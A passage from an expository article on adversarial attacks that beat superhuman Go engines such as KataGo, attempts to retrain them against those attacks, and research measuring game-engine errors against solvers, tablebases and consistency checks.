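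This is good evidence that the network responds to the closed loop itself. It doesn't show that those channels count anything, so Wu's account of repeated counting remains a hypothesis. The error may also start before layer 26. When the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on loops, the two networks began to differ clearly around layer 21, although the same channels at layer 26 stood out again.

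In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, one player noticed that in the published games KataGo had also failed to kill a big loop belonging to the adversary, and called this the opposite mistake. It looks more like the same mistake, since repeated counting would make any loop seem safe, whichever player owned it. Another poster expected errors in both directions, as happens with ladders, where engines sometimes try to escape a ladder that works and sometimes treat one that doesn't as a threat.

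### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*.

He first places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it with a loop of stones. He then surrounds the loop and secures the capture before KataGo defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* adds that he played in the corners to distract KataGo.

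Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues point out that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes, and KataGo could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither.

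Other players worked out the method from the published games. One poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick* got KataGo to abandon a large group but had neglected the rest of the board and lost. Another beat KataGo at 50 playouts, a setting that is probably slightly below superhuman strength.

### The same blind spot in other engines

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and the Chinese engine Fine Art. Without further training, the researchers' adversary did much less well against other engines, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

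These figures understate how far the engines share the weakness, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies and so repeatedly mispredicted the other engines' moves. A novice-level player should also have no chance against either engine, and CHAI estimates that even the best humans would struggle to win 1% of their games.

Wu tested four independently trained engines, and all of them misjudged loops in the same way. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, he suggests that the attack transfers less well than the misjudgment because each engine plays differently earlier in the game. For example, an engine that plays hard for a larger margin leaves more of its opponent's moves unanswered, which gives the attacker more time.

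### Easy to see, hard to discover

In most of these games, the network makes a visible error by failing to save the loop. According to PC Gamer, Pelrine said a human opponent would find his encirclement "easy to spot". A competent player looking at the board shortly before move 189 can see, without an engine's help, what KataGo has missed.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it or used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Some people already knew that engines had trouble with loops, but nobody had realised that an opponent could cause it consistently.

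KataGo's weakness with large loops most likely went unnoticed because people almost never tested it. Large, vulnerable loops are very rare in normal games, and to build one on purpose a player has to make moves that look terrible and leave KataGo most of the board. A player trying to play well would have no reason to do that. The passing attack went unnoticed because it doesn't work under the rules people use. CHAI suggests that players might otherwise have found it much earlier.

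Players now know about the attack and can watch for it. KataGo's developers have added loops to its training, but FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defences have reduced the weakness without removing it. The traps that work against deeper search involve more plausible moves and are harder for people to judge. The team needed an expert to identify the last point at which KataGo could still have won.

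## Why retraining has not removed the weakness

Once KataGo was known to lose large loops of stones, the obvious fix was to train it on them. In December 2022, its developers began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. They added more positions as players on Go servers found other loops that the engine misplayed, and the share of games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

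The original adversary eventually stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues retrained it against KataGo's network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

Several of the same researchers then attacked two later KataGo networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The first, from December 2023, had received more than three times as much training on loops as the May 2023 network, but a retrained adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new attack differed mainly in using a bigger, more oblong loop.

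Pelrine learned both newer attacks from the game records. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the 2023 attack. In the game he won, his last threat against the loop also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones, so it would have been a natural move even for a player who wasn't attacking the loop. The bigger loop was much easier to use, and he beat the same network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

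### The gift attack

Another adversary found a weakness that did not involve loops. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

The attack relies on superko, a rule that extends the ban on retaking a ko to the whole board. In the version used here, no move may recreate any earlier board position. The attack goes like this:

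1. The adversary has a group inside KataGo's territory that will die unless it gets a second eye.
2. KataGo has a single stone in the space where that eye could form. It adds a second stone, and the adversary can now capture both.
3. The adversary captures them by playing one stone.
4. KataGo wants to capture that stone in return, but this would restore the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it.
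5. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary completes the second eye.

KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat that changed the position elsewhere, so the attack works best when few threats are available.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, follows one game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 263 the adversary made one eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would let it save its group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, and the group was alive three moves later. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

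The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, but the forbidden recapture only becomes relevant after the adversary has taken the stones, so the search has to continue past the gift to find the problem.

Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was not a side effect of recent training. After he added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all of roughly 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

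### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had been fixing attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training a 2022 KataGo network against the original adversary, then training the adversary against the improved network, and so on for nine rounds. The network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. That 18% was a far larger share than KataGo's developers gave to loops.

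In each round, the network soon beat the adversary it was practising against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although these adversaries play ordinary Go very badly. The ninth adversary, which the final network had not practised against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries attacked loops. They differed mostly in the group they placed inside the loop, which was very large in the second round, contained kos in the seventh and eighth, and was a small diamond in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can save the loop by capturing the inside group in time, but the network had to learn each variation more or less separately.

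Tseng and colleagues call an engine "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, told when to take over, could not consistently do substantially better. None of their defended networks meets this standard. It is demanding because an amateur who can find the saving move might not have noticed the danger without being told when to take over.

The extra training also seems to have made the network somewhat weaker overall. When both networks used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, though it was still clearly superhuman. The researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple, which may explain some of the decline.

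### The atari attack and the horizon effect

To test the final network against a less closely related opponent, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered loops, and trained it against this network. The resulting adversary also attacked loops, but in a new way, and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The attack uses bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones of the same colour, side by side with a one-point gap between them. The connection is normally very reliable because the gap contains two empty points, so if the opponent plays on one, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other.

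The adversary gets KataGo to build a loop held together by several of these joints. The adversary then surrounds the loop, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and plays in the gap of one joint. KataGo connects, as it would in almost any other game. This fills one of the loop's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole loop on its next move. KataGo should have captured some of the stones in atari instead.

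The gift and atari attacks both weaken quickly when KataGo searches more. The gift attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and the atari attack's falls to 4% at 4,096. This is consistent with some readers' view that the attacks exploit a horizon effect, in which the collapse is just too far ahead for the network to detect. The adversaries normally used 600 visits to KataGo's 512, but this difference doesn't fully explain their wins, because they won at least 13% of their games even with no search at all.

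The losses aren't very deep, though. The gift goes wrong within a few moves, and the loop is captured immediately after KataGo connects. A program that examined every move to a fixed depth, like the one that lost Berliner's bishop, would easily find that capture. KataGo probably misses it because the policy gives the capturing move a very low probability. This is a horizon effect only in the loose sense that the search hasn't examined the bad outcome.

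Pelrine could make the gift attack work when KataGo used one visit, but failed at 256 and 512. The researchers hypothesize that KataGo has to prioritize that part of the board enough to offer the gift, but not so much that it searches the next few moves and finds the result. This balance gets harder to strike as the search grows, which may explain why the attack failed at higher visit counts.

The cyclic attack does not have this problem, because it works best when KataGo ignores the area completely. Its trap can also be many moves long, which makes it more like the classic horizon effect than either of the newer attacks is. That length helps explain why the attack still works at 65,536 visits.

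### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudged loops because its convolutional network passed information mostly between neighbouring points. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, a type designed for images, entirely through self-play.

The new engine learned more slowly than a convolutional one and needed far more search to play well. At 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was slightly above the highest any human had reached. It won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, Ryan Li played the flying dagger opening. The transformer had trained without the positions that KataGo's developers added to correct KataGo's play in this opening, and FAR AI's commentary on the game suggests that it had developed the same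 weakness.

The transformer also had the weakness with loops. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine found it the easiest of the defended engines to beat. The researchers also built a position by hand on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

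So networks that aren't convolutional can misjudge loops too. Wu's idea that a network counts the same liberties or eyes repeatedly could still be right, since a transformer might learn a similar shortcut. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an engine that only plays itself is unlikely to explore such strange positions.

However, self-play can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. The convolutional network lost to the original adversary in about 70% of games that started from positions with loops. Large loops are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

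Their other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24% of its games. This is an improvement, but the games came from only 24 starting positions, and nobody retrained the adversary against the new network. KataGo's training on loops had also defeated the original adversary, but that defence failed once the adversary could adapt.

KataGo itself adopted transformers in mid-2026. AI Sensei, which analyses customers' games with KataGo, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights at about the same speed, but gives no results for loops. Neither does the log of KataGo's public training run, which still ended with the April networks in early July 2026. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect improvement, especially if the new networks also train on the loop positions that the vision transformer was not trained on. But a good score against the old adversaries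 would be little evidence of how the new networks would do against a new one.

### A list of bugs or a reserve of misjudgments

One way to see this history is that KataGo's developers are working through a list of bugs. The list must be finite, because the board has a finite number of positions. Training may be able to fix enough of them, or there may be so many rare misjudgments that a determined attacker will always find another.

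Wu leans towards the second view. In the conversation that Go Magic adapted, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he thinks the underlying problem is unsolved. One of his examples is the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a loop, two eyes that look false can both be real, because the stones around them are also connected around the other side of the loop. This confuses people at first, but they usually understand it after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of many different versions.

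The attack can arise in many different positions. Suppose two groups are racing to capture each other. Each has between one and ten liberties and one of six eye sizes. They share between zero and four liberties, and a ko favours one side, the other or neither. That makes 10² × 6² × 5 × 3 = 54,000 combinations. A third group with its own liberties and eyes multiplies the number by 60, to more than three million, before counting the shape of the loop or the rest of the board. A network can generalize across most of these, but the attacker needs only a few where it doesn't.

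If training were close to eliminating every attack that works, new attacks should take increasing amounts of computation to develop. The table shows how much additional training each adversary needed, measured in days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days).

| Network attacked | Additional GPU-days | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 97% | – |
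| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 5,114 | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 409 | – | 78% |

The first adversary was trained from scratch, while the others built on earlier ones. Including that earlier training, total compute rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary to 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network. But an attacker who already has a working adversary needs only the additional compute, and this fell for KataGo's own networks. The adversary for the last of these networks took 293 additional GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. Tseng and colleagues attribute some of the drop to luck and a more efficient training schedule, so it doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat, but it does make it hard to argue that attackers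 were running out of weaknesses.

The nine-round experiment was more encouraging for the defence. The 5,114 GPU-days cover all nine adversaries, and training these and the original adversary took 26% as much compute as training the final network. By the same newer estimates, the original adversary had taken only 10% as much compute as its target (Wang and colleagues had put this at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute). The atari adversary took less, at 5%, but it stopped improving before it could beat the final network at high visits. So did another new adversary, which opened its games by passing several times.

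These failed attempts are weak evidence that the network was safe, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary did beat the final network at high visits, and it won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two networks had learned about loops from different examples but shared some weaknesses.

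The results up to May 2024 therefore suggest that many misjudgments remained to be exploited, rather than a few bugs. KataGo has trained for more than two years since then, so its current networks may be considerably harder to attack. An attacker also needs either a lot of computing power and access to the network's outputs, or a skilled player who can copy a published attack.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so a more efficient way to find attacks would allow training against many more. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the engine keep learning while an attacker is probing it. All the networks they attacked were frozen, so each adversary could play as many games as it needed to find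 a mistake that the network would keep making.

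## Errors found only by comparison with perfect play

The errors in the previous sections are a biased sample, because they became known when somebody noticed them. Spectators saw AlphaGo add stones to a doomed chain, and forum users complained about Leela's endgames. People report moves that look absurd or lose a famous game, but not quiet moves that turn a win into a draw unnoticed. The adversaries that beat KataGo didn't rely on human judgement, but their training rewarded wins, so they mostly found errors that decide games. Famous blunders also don't show how often engines err, because nobody counted the moves that were fine.

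To count errors fairly, researchers need a test they can apply to every move in a set, including moves that look ordinary. They have compared engines with exact solutions and deeper searches, and have looked for evaluations that contradict each other.

### Chess endings

Tablebases contain exact results because programmers build them backwards from checkmate. They first mark the positions where a player can give mate at once, then the positions where every move allows that, and so on until they find no more wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, announced the first free seven-piece set on the chess site Lichess.

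Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endings. They used every position in which the choice of move could change the result, and counted a mistake only when Leela's move did change it, so a slow win counted as correct. The table shows the four-piece results for a strong network from 2021. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

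| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, Leela's strong network chose a wrong move in about one position in 430 without search and about one in 29,000 with a search of 400 visits. A network from very early in training was wrong in one position in ten without search and one in 120 with it. Longer searches reduced the errors further. In drawn positions with queen against rook, the strong network's error rate was 2% without search, 0.03% with 400 visits and 0.001% with 1,600.

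These rates give equal weight to every position, including many that no sensible game would reach, so they aren't rates per game.

### The network or the search

Haque and colleagues also looked at whether individual mistakes came from the policy output or the value output, since either can be wrong. In each of these three positions, one move wins and another only draws.

| Winning move | Drawing move | Policy (winning, drawing) | Value (winning, drawing) | What happened |
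|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to g1 | Queen to a1 | 9.7%, 10.7% | 0.35, 0.01 | The search corrected the policy after a few visits |
| King to d3 | King to c3 | 28.4%, 32.3% | 0.85, 0.91 | The search was wrong until about 12,000 visits |
| Pawn to d4 | King to b3 | 35.6%, 34.8% | 0.11, 0.15 | The policy was right, but the search was wrong until about 2,700 visits |

In the last position, Leela would have played the right move if it hadn't searched. The search initially relied on the value output, which rated the drawing move slightly higher than the winning one, and found the win only when it had looked deep enough to confirm it. According to Haque's thesis of the same title (2021), searching gives a worse result than not searching whenever the value output is wrong throughout the positions that follow a move.

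A strong player would probably have missed most of the mistakes Leela still made when it searched. In the queen-against-rook ending, Leela with 400 visits went wrong only where the win, or the punishment for a bad move, was many moves away, and nothing visible on the board would show that. This is a guess, because Haque and colleagues didn't show the positions to any players.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The researchers had set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, which may have weakened it.

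In one ending, White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn. Stockfish threw away the win in only 0.26% of these positions, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of those mistakes. Sadmine and colleagues remark that human players don't usually miss the chance to take such a pawn. But they counted all attacked pawns, whether or not taking the pawn would have won, so some of the captures may have been traps. In the four endings where they added a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

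### Late Go endgames

Go has no tablebases, but the exact solver that Husna and Müller used can solve late endgames in which safe stones have divided the board into small, separate areas. In *Analysing KataGo*, they tested KataGo on problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each of the original 22 problems, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

Husna and Müller also tested two larger sets of mostly easier positions, and a modified version of each problem with clearer boundaries between the areas. They ran each test five times and averaged the results. The percentages are for the stronger of the two networks they used.

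| Set | Positions | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The harder problems often have only one or two correct moves, while many of the easier positions have between four and ten.

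An engine that is right 98.3% of the time has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in six moves. When KataGo, using 500 visits per move, played against the solver from won positions in the third set, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weaker network improved steadily on the hard problems but only reached about 60%. The stronger network improved at first and then got worse.

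In one of the modified problems, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances, so its choice between them was partly luck. In one of the original problems, only the move K1 wins. After 25,600 visits, almost all of KataGo's further search went to the losing move F11, and it never put White's chances above 40% with any move. In Haque and colleagues' chess examples, a deep enough search found a forced win, but KataGo's search didn't get that far in these two problems, even with more than 200,000 visits.

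Many of the mistakes involved long corridors, narrow strips of unclaimed points where several moves are worth nearly the same. KataGo often made a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. Such a mistake can change the winner, even though it changes the score by only a point or so and no group dies. Most players would probably think the move was reasonable. Husna and Müller call some of these endgames simple, but they compared KataGo only with the solver, not with human players. The network they tested is several years old.

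### Nim

Some games have a short rule that gives the right move in every position. Nim is the standard example. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write each heap as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
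| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If all the totals are even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making them all even. Here the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two in that heap and changes the totals to 0, 2, 2 and 4.

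In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style engine on Nim. In one position, the engine's policy assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. After more than four million visits, the search still hadn't found the winning move. The published percentages imply that it had visited that move only about nine times. The value output correctly rated taking eight counters as bad, but this didn't lead the search to the winning move.

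The engine did worse as Zhou and Riis added heaps. Its value output correctly distinguished won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, a tiny number compared with chess or Go.

Nim is difficult because every counter matters. Someone who sees most of a chessboard can usually guess who is ahead, but hiding one heap in Nim can make it impossible to tell who is winning, because its size can change whether the totals are odd or even. This kind of odd-or-even rule is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

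Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two ways. First, they replaced the network with a table that stored each five-heap position separately. The evidence from this test is mixed, because the policy became about twice as accurate but the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning. Second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the odd-or-even problem, and the network learned the right strategy within ten rounds of training.

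Zhou and Riis's Nim engine was small and had little training compared with KataGo, and they don't claim to have shown that self-play can never master Nim. The engine wasn't superhuman, since anyone who knows the rule for perfect play would beat it. Its mistakes are easy to check by hand, but someone who didn't know the rule would see nothing wrong with them. KataGo has similar trouble with the hand-built position of separate columns, though the rule for that position is easier to see from the board.

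### Winning games without mastering the game

Zhou and Riis call an engine a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds a correct move in every legal position. A champion can avoid the positions it would misplay. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player can memorise the winning first move, which is to take both counters from the larger heap. But playing well from an arbitrary later position requires knowing whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

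*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports such errors in Chomp, a game in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. On a 10 by 11 board, an AlphaZero-style engine chose a correct move only 47% of the time. After training on correct moves from an exact solver, it made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but it still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play.

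Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, which researchers solved in 1988. The ordinary engine matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games and played none of them perfectly. Its first mismatch usually came within the first two moves. The solver's scores favour faster wins, so some of the mismatches may have been slack moves that didn't change the result. Others did change it. In the sample game they published, the position swings repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing. They didn't test whether people would notice the mistakes, or show that their engine was stronger than the best human players.

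### Openings and middlegames

Nobody can solve the opening or middlegame of chess or of full-size Go. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and tablebases cover positions with at most seven. Each added piece multiplies the number of positions, and Haque's thesis puts the number of possible continuations from the start at 10¹²³ or more. The Go solver works only when safe stones have already divided the board. Exact error rates therefore come from the simplest part of each game and can't be soundly extended to the rest.

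The usual substitute for perfect play is a deeper search, as in KataGo's opening books for the 9 by 9 board. The 2026 edition contains about 70% more data than the 2024 one. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* reports that many of the large changes in evaluation were in moves that the old book had rated close to a draw but a few percentage points worse than the best move. Some of these moves turned out much worse than they had looked, while at least one that had looked bad now seems to hold a draw. Many of the millions of positions in the books changed completely from winning to losing, but all of these were deep in their variations. Wu's project has found no major opening line that the new analysis refuted.

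The announcement suggests that readers can find the cause of a disagreement by playing the two editions against each other, with each side following the book that gives it the better chances, until they reach the tactic that one book missed. The announcement doesn't mention any player who had spotted these errors before the new analysis. Some of the doubtful moves already had poor predicted scores in the old estimates, which was a warning. The 2026 book could also be wrong, so counting the changed verdicts would not give the number of errors.

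*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo with 1,000 visits to judge moves from 200 full-board games by professionals and 200 by various tournament engines. Moves that lost more than three points counted as errors.

| Positions counted | Engines' error rate | Professionals' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Before either side's chance of winning first passed 90% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

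The engines look four times worse than professionals in the first row because they gave up points when winning and played on in hopeless positions where professionals would have resigned. The second row is a better comparison, but it may understate the engines' errors. Their games were often decided early, so fewer of their later moves counted, and even professionals make almost no errors in the first 40 moves.

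Cerioli and colleagues warn that using KataGo to judge moves may favour engines built like it, and that KataGo can misjudge positions. If it evaluates a doomed loop of stones as safe, it will also rate the move that abandons the loop as sound. The three-point threshold also excludes the half-point mistakes that the exact solver found. Cerioli and colleagues don't say how many of the errors a professional would have recognised without KataGo.

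An engine of a different type can sometimes expose a mistake that a deeper search of the same type would miss. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela, playing against Stockfish, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions. An alpha-beta search would normally find such a mate almost instantly. A strong player might find it too, though Zhou and Riis didn't test that.

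### Evaluations that contradict each other

Researchers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. If an engine gives different evaluations to two positions that must have the same value, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four tests of this kind to Leela, using 400 visits per position:

- **Rotation and reflection.** If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, turning or flipping the board changes nothing.
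- **Swapping colours.** If White and Black exchange positions and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves.** If the engine is right about the best move, its evaluation should stay about the same after that move.

The rotation test used 200,000 artificial positions, and each of the other tests used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The differences in the table are on Leela's scale from −1 to +1.

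| Test | Differ by more than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping colours | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force mate.

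Leela's evaluations became more consistent as search increased. The share of recommended moves that shifted the evaluation by more than 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one visit to 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the inconsistencies larger. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling, so the rates in the table depend heavily on how researchers choose the positions.

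Stockfish also failed all four tests. Its evaluations of rotated positions differed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.09% for Leela. This comparison overstates the gap because Stockfish treats a large advantage as a certain win, which exaggerates the differences between its evaluations.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, doubt that such tests reveal much about Stockfish. They repeated an earlier study that had searched only ten plies and included many artificial positions. When they swapped the colours, about 10% of the evaluations failed even the most lenient test, which allowed a difference of up to a pawn. With positions from real games, close to 1% failed. In a sample of 200 such positions, a deep enough search always removed the contradictions.

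Martin and colleagues traced most of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, and because Stockfish skips or shortens many lines, it then searches a different tree. They conclude that this is a normal feature of the search, not a bug. That seems right about the code, but the evaluations can still be wrong. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead after searching 20 plies. With the colours swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. The two figures should match, so at least one must be off by three-quarters of a pawn or more.

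An engine can pass the tests even if its evaluation is wrong. For example, it could mistake a fortress for a win in both the original position and its reflection. An engine that fails the tests may still choose good moves, because it can overrate every move and still rank them correctly.

Fluri and colleagues say that a chess novice could recognise these failures. A novice who sees both evaluations and knows that they should match can spot the failure, but can't tell which evaluation is wrong. In a game, only one of the two positions is on the board. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who said that serious analysis needs a search much deeper than ten plies and that the importance of a change in evaluation depends on the position. Neither study asked players to pick out the wrong evaluations without seeing the matching position.

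## How well people tell bad engine moves from good strange ones

Exact solvers and deeper searches can find an error without a person having to spot it, but someone watching a game usually has only an impression that a move looks wrong. Observers can take a sound move for a mistake (a false alarm) or a mistake for a sound move (a miss). How often each happens depends on the engine as well as the observer. If an engine rarely errs, most of the moves that even a very good judge flags as mistakes will be sound.

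### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 1 in 200 of an engine's moves is a serious error, that half of these errors look bizarre to a strong player, and that 2% of the engine's sound moves look bizarre too. The numbers are only illustrative. In 20,000 moves, they give:

| | Look bizarre | Look ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound moves | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
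| All moves | 448 | 19,552 | 20,000 |

Only 50 of the 448 bizarre moves are errors, or about 11%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(error | bizarre) = (0.005 × 0.5) / (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.11

A spectator who calls every bizarre move a mistake is therefore wrong roughly eight times out of nine. Bizarre moves are still more likely to be errors than moves in general, at 11% compared with 0.5%. But the other 50 errors are among ordinary-looking moves, at a rate of about one in 390, and looking for strange moves won't find them.

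The chance that a bizarre move is an error depends heavily on how often the engine errs. Cerioli and colleagues counted as errors 2.1% of the moves that tournament engines made before either side was clearly winning. With that rate and the same two assumptions about how moves look, about 35% of bizarre moves would be errors.

### Sound moves that looked like mistakes

The best-known example of a good move mistaken for a bad one is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals normally avoided such moves early in the game because they let the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge. One English-language commentator called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won, and professionals came to admire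 the move.

Google put the probability of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Lee's wedge in game four. Move 37 was apparently good, but most of the professionals who found the best reply to the wedge consider the wedge unsound. A low probability therefore only means that people seldom play a move, and doesn't indicate whether the move is good.

During the fifth game, Hassabis, a member of AlphaGo's own team, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on because it didn't know a standard tactic. Redmond thought that move 48 resembled the mistake in game four. Chagnon's *Flesh, Blood, and Ego* reports that analysts agreed AlphaGo was making errors and that some of the audience laughed. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, and Hassabis wrote in his match log that the early move that had seemed wrong may have been "creative and effective".

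It may still have been a mistake. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed, but in game four the estimate fell only several moves after the real mistake. A player can also lose points in one corner and still win, and Redmond called the game close throughout. The spectators were wrong to expect another collapse, but they had watched one two days earlier and had good reason to think an error was more likely than usual.

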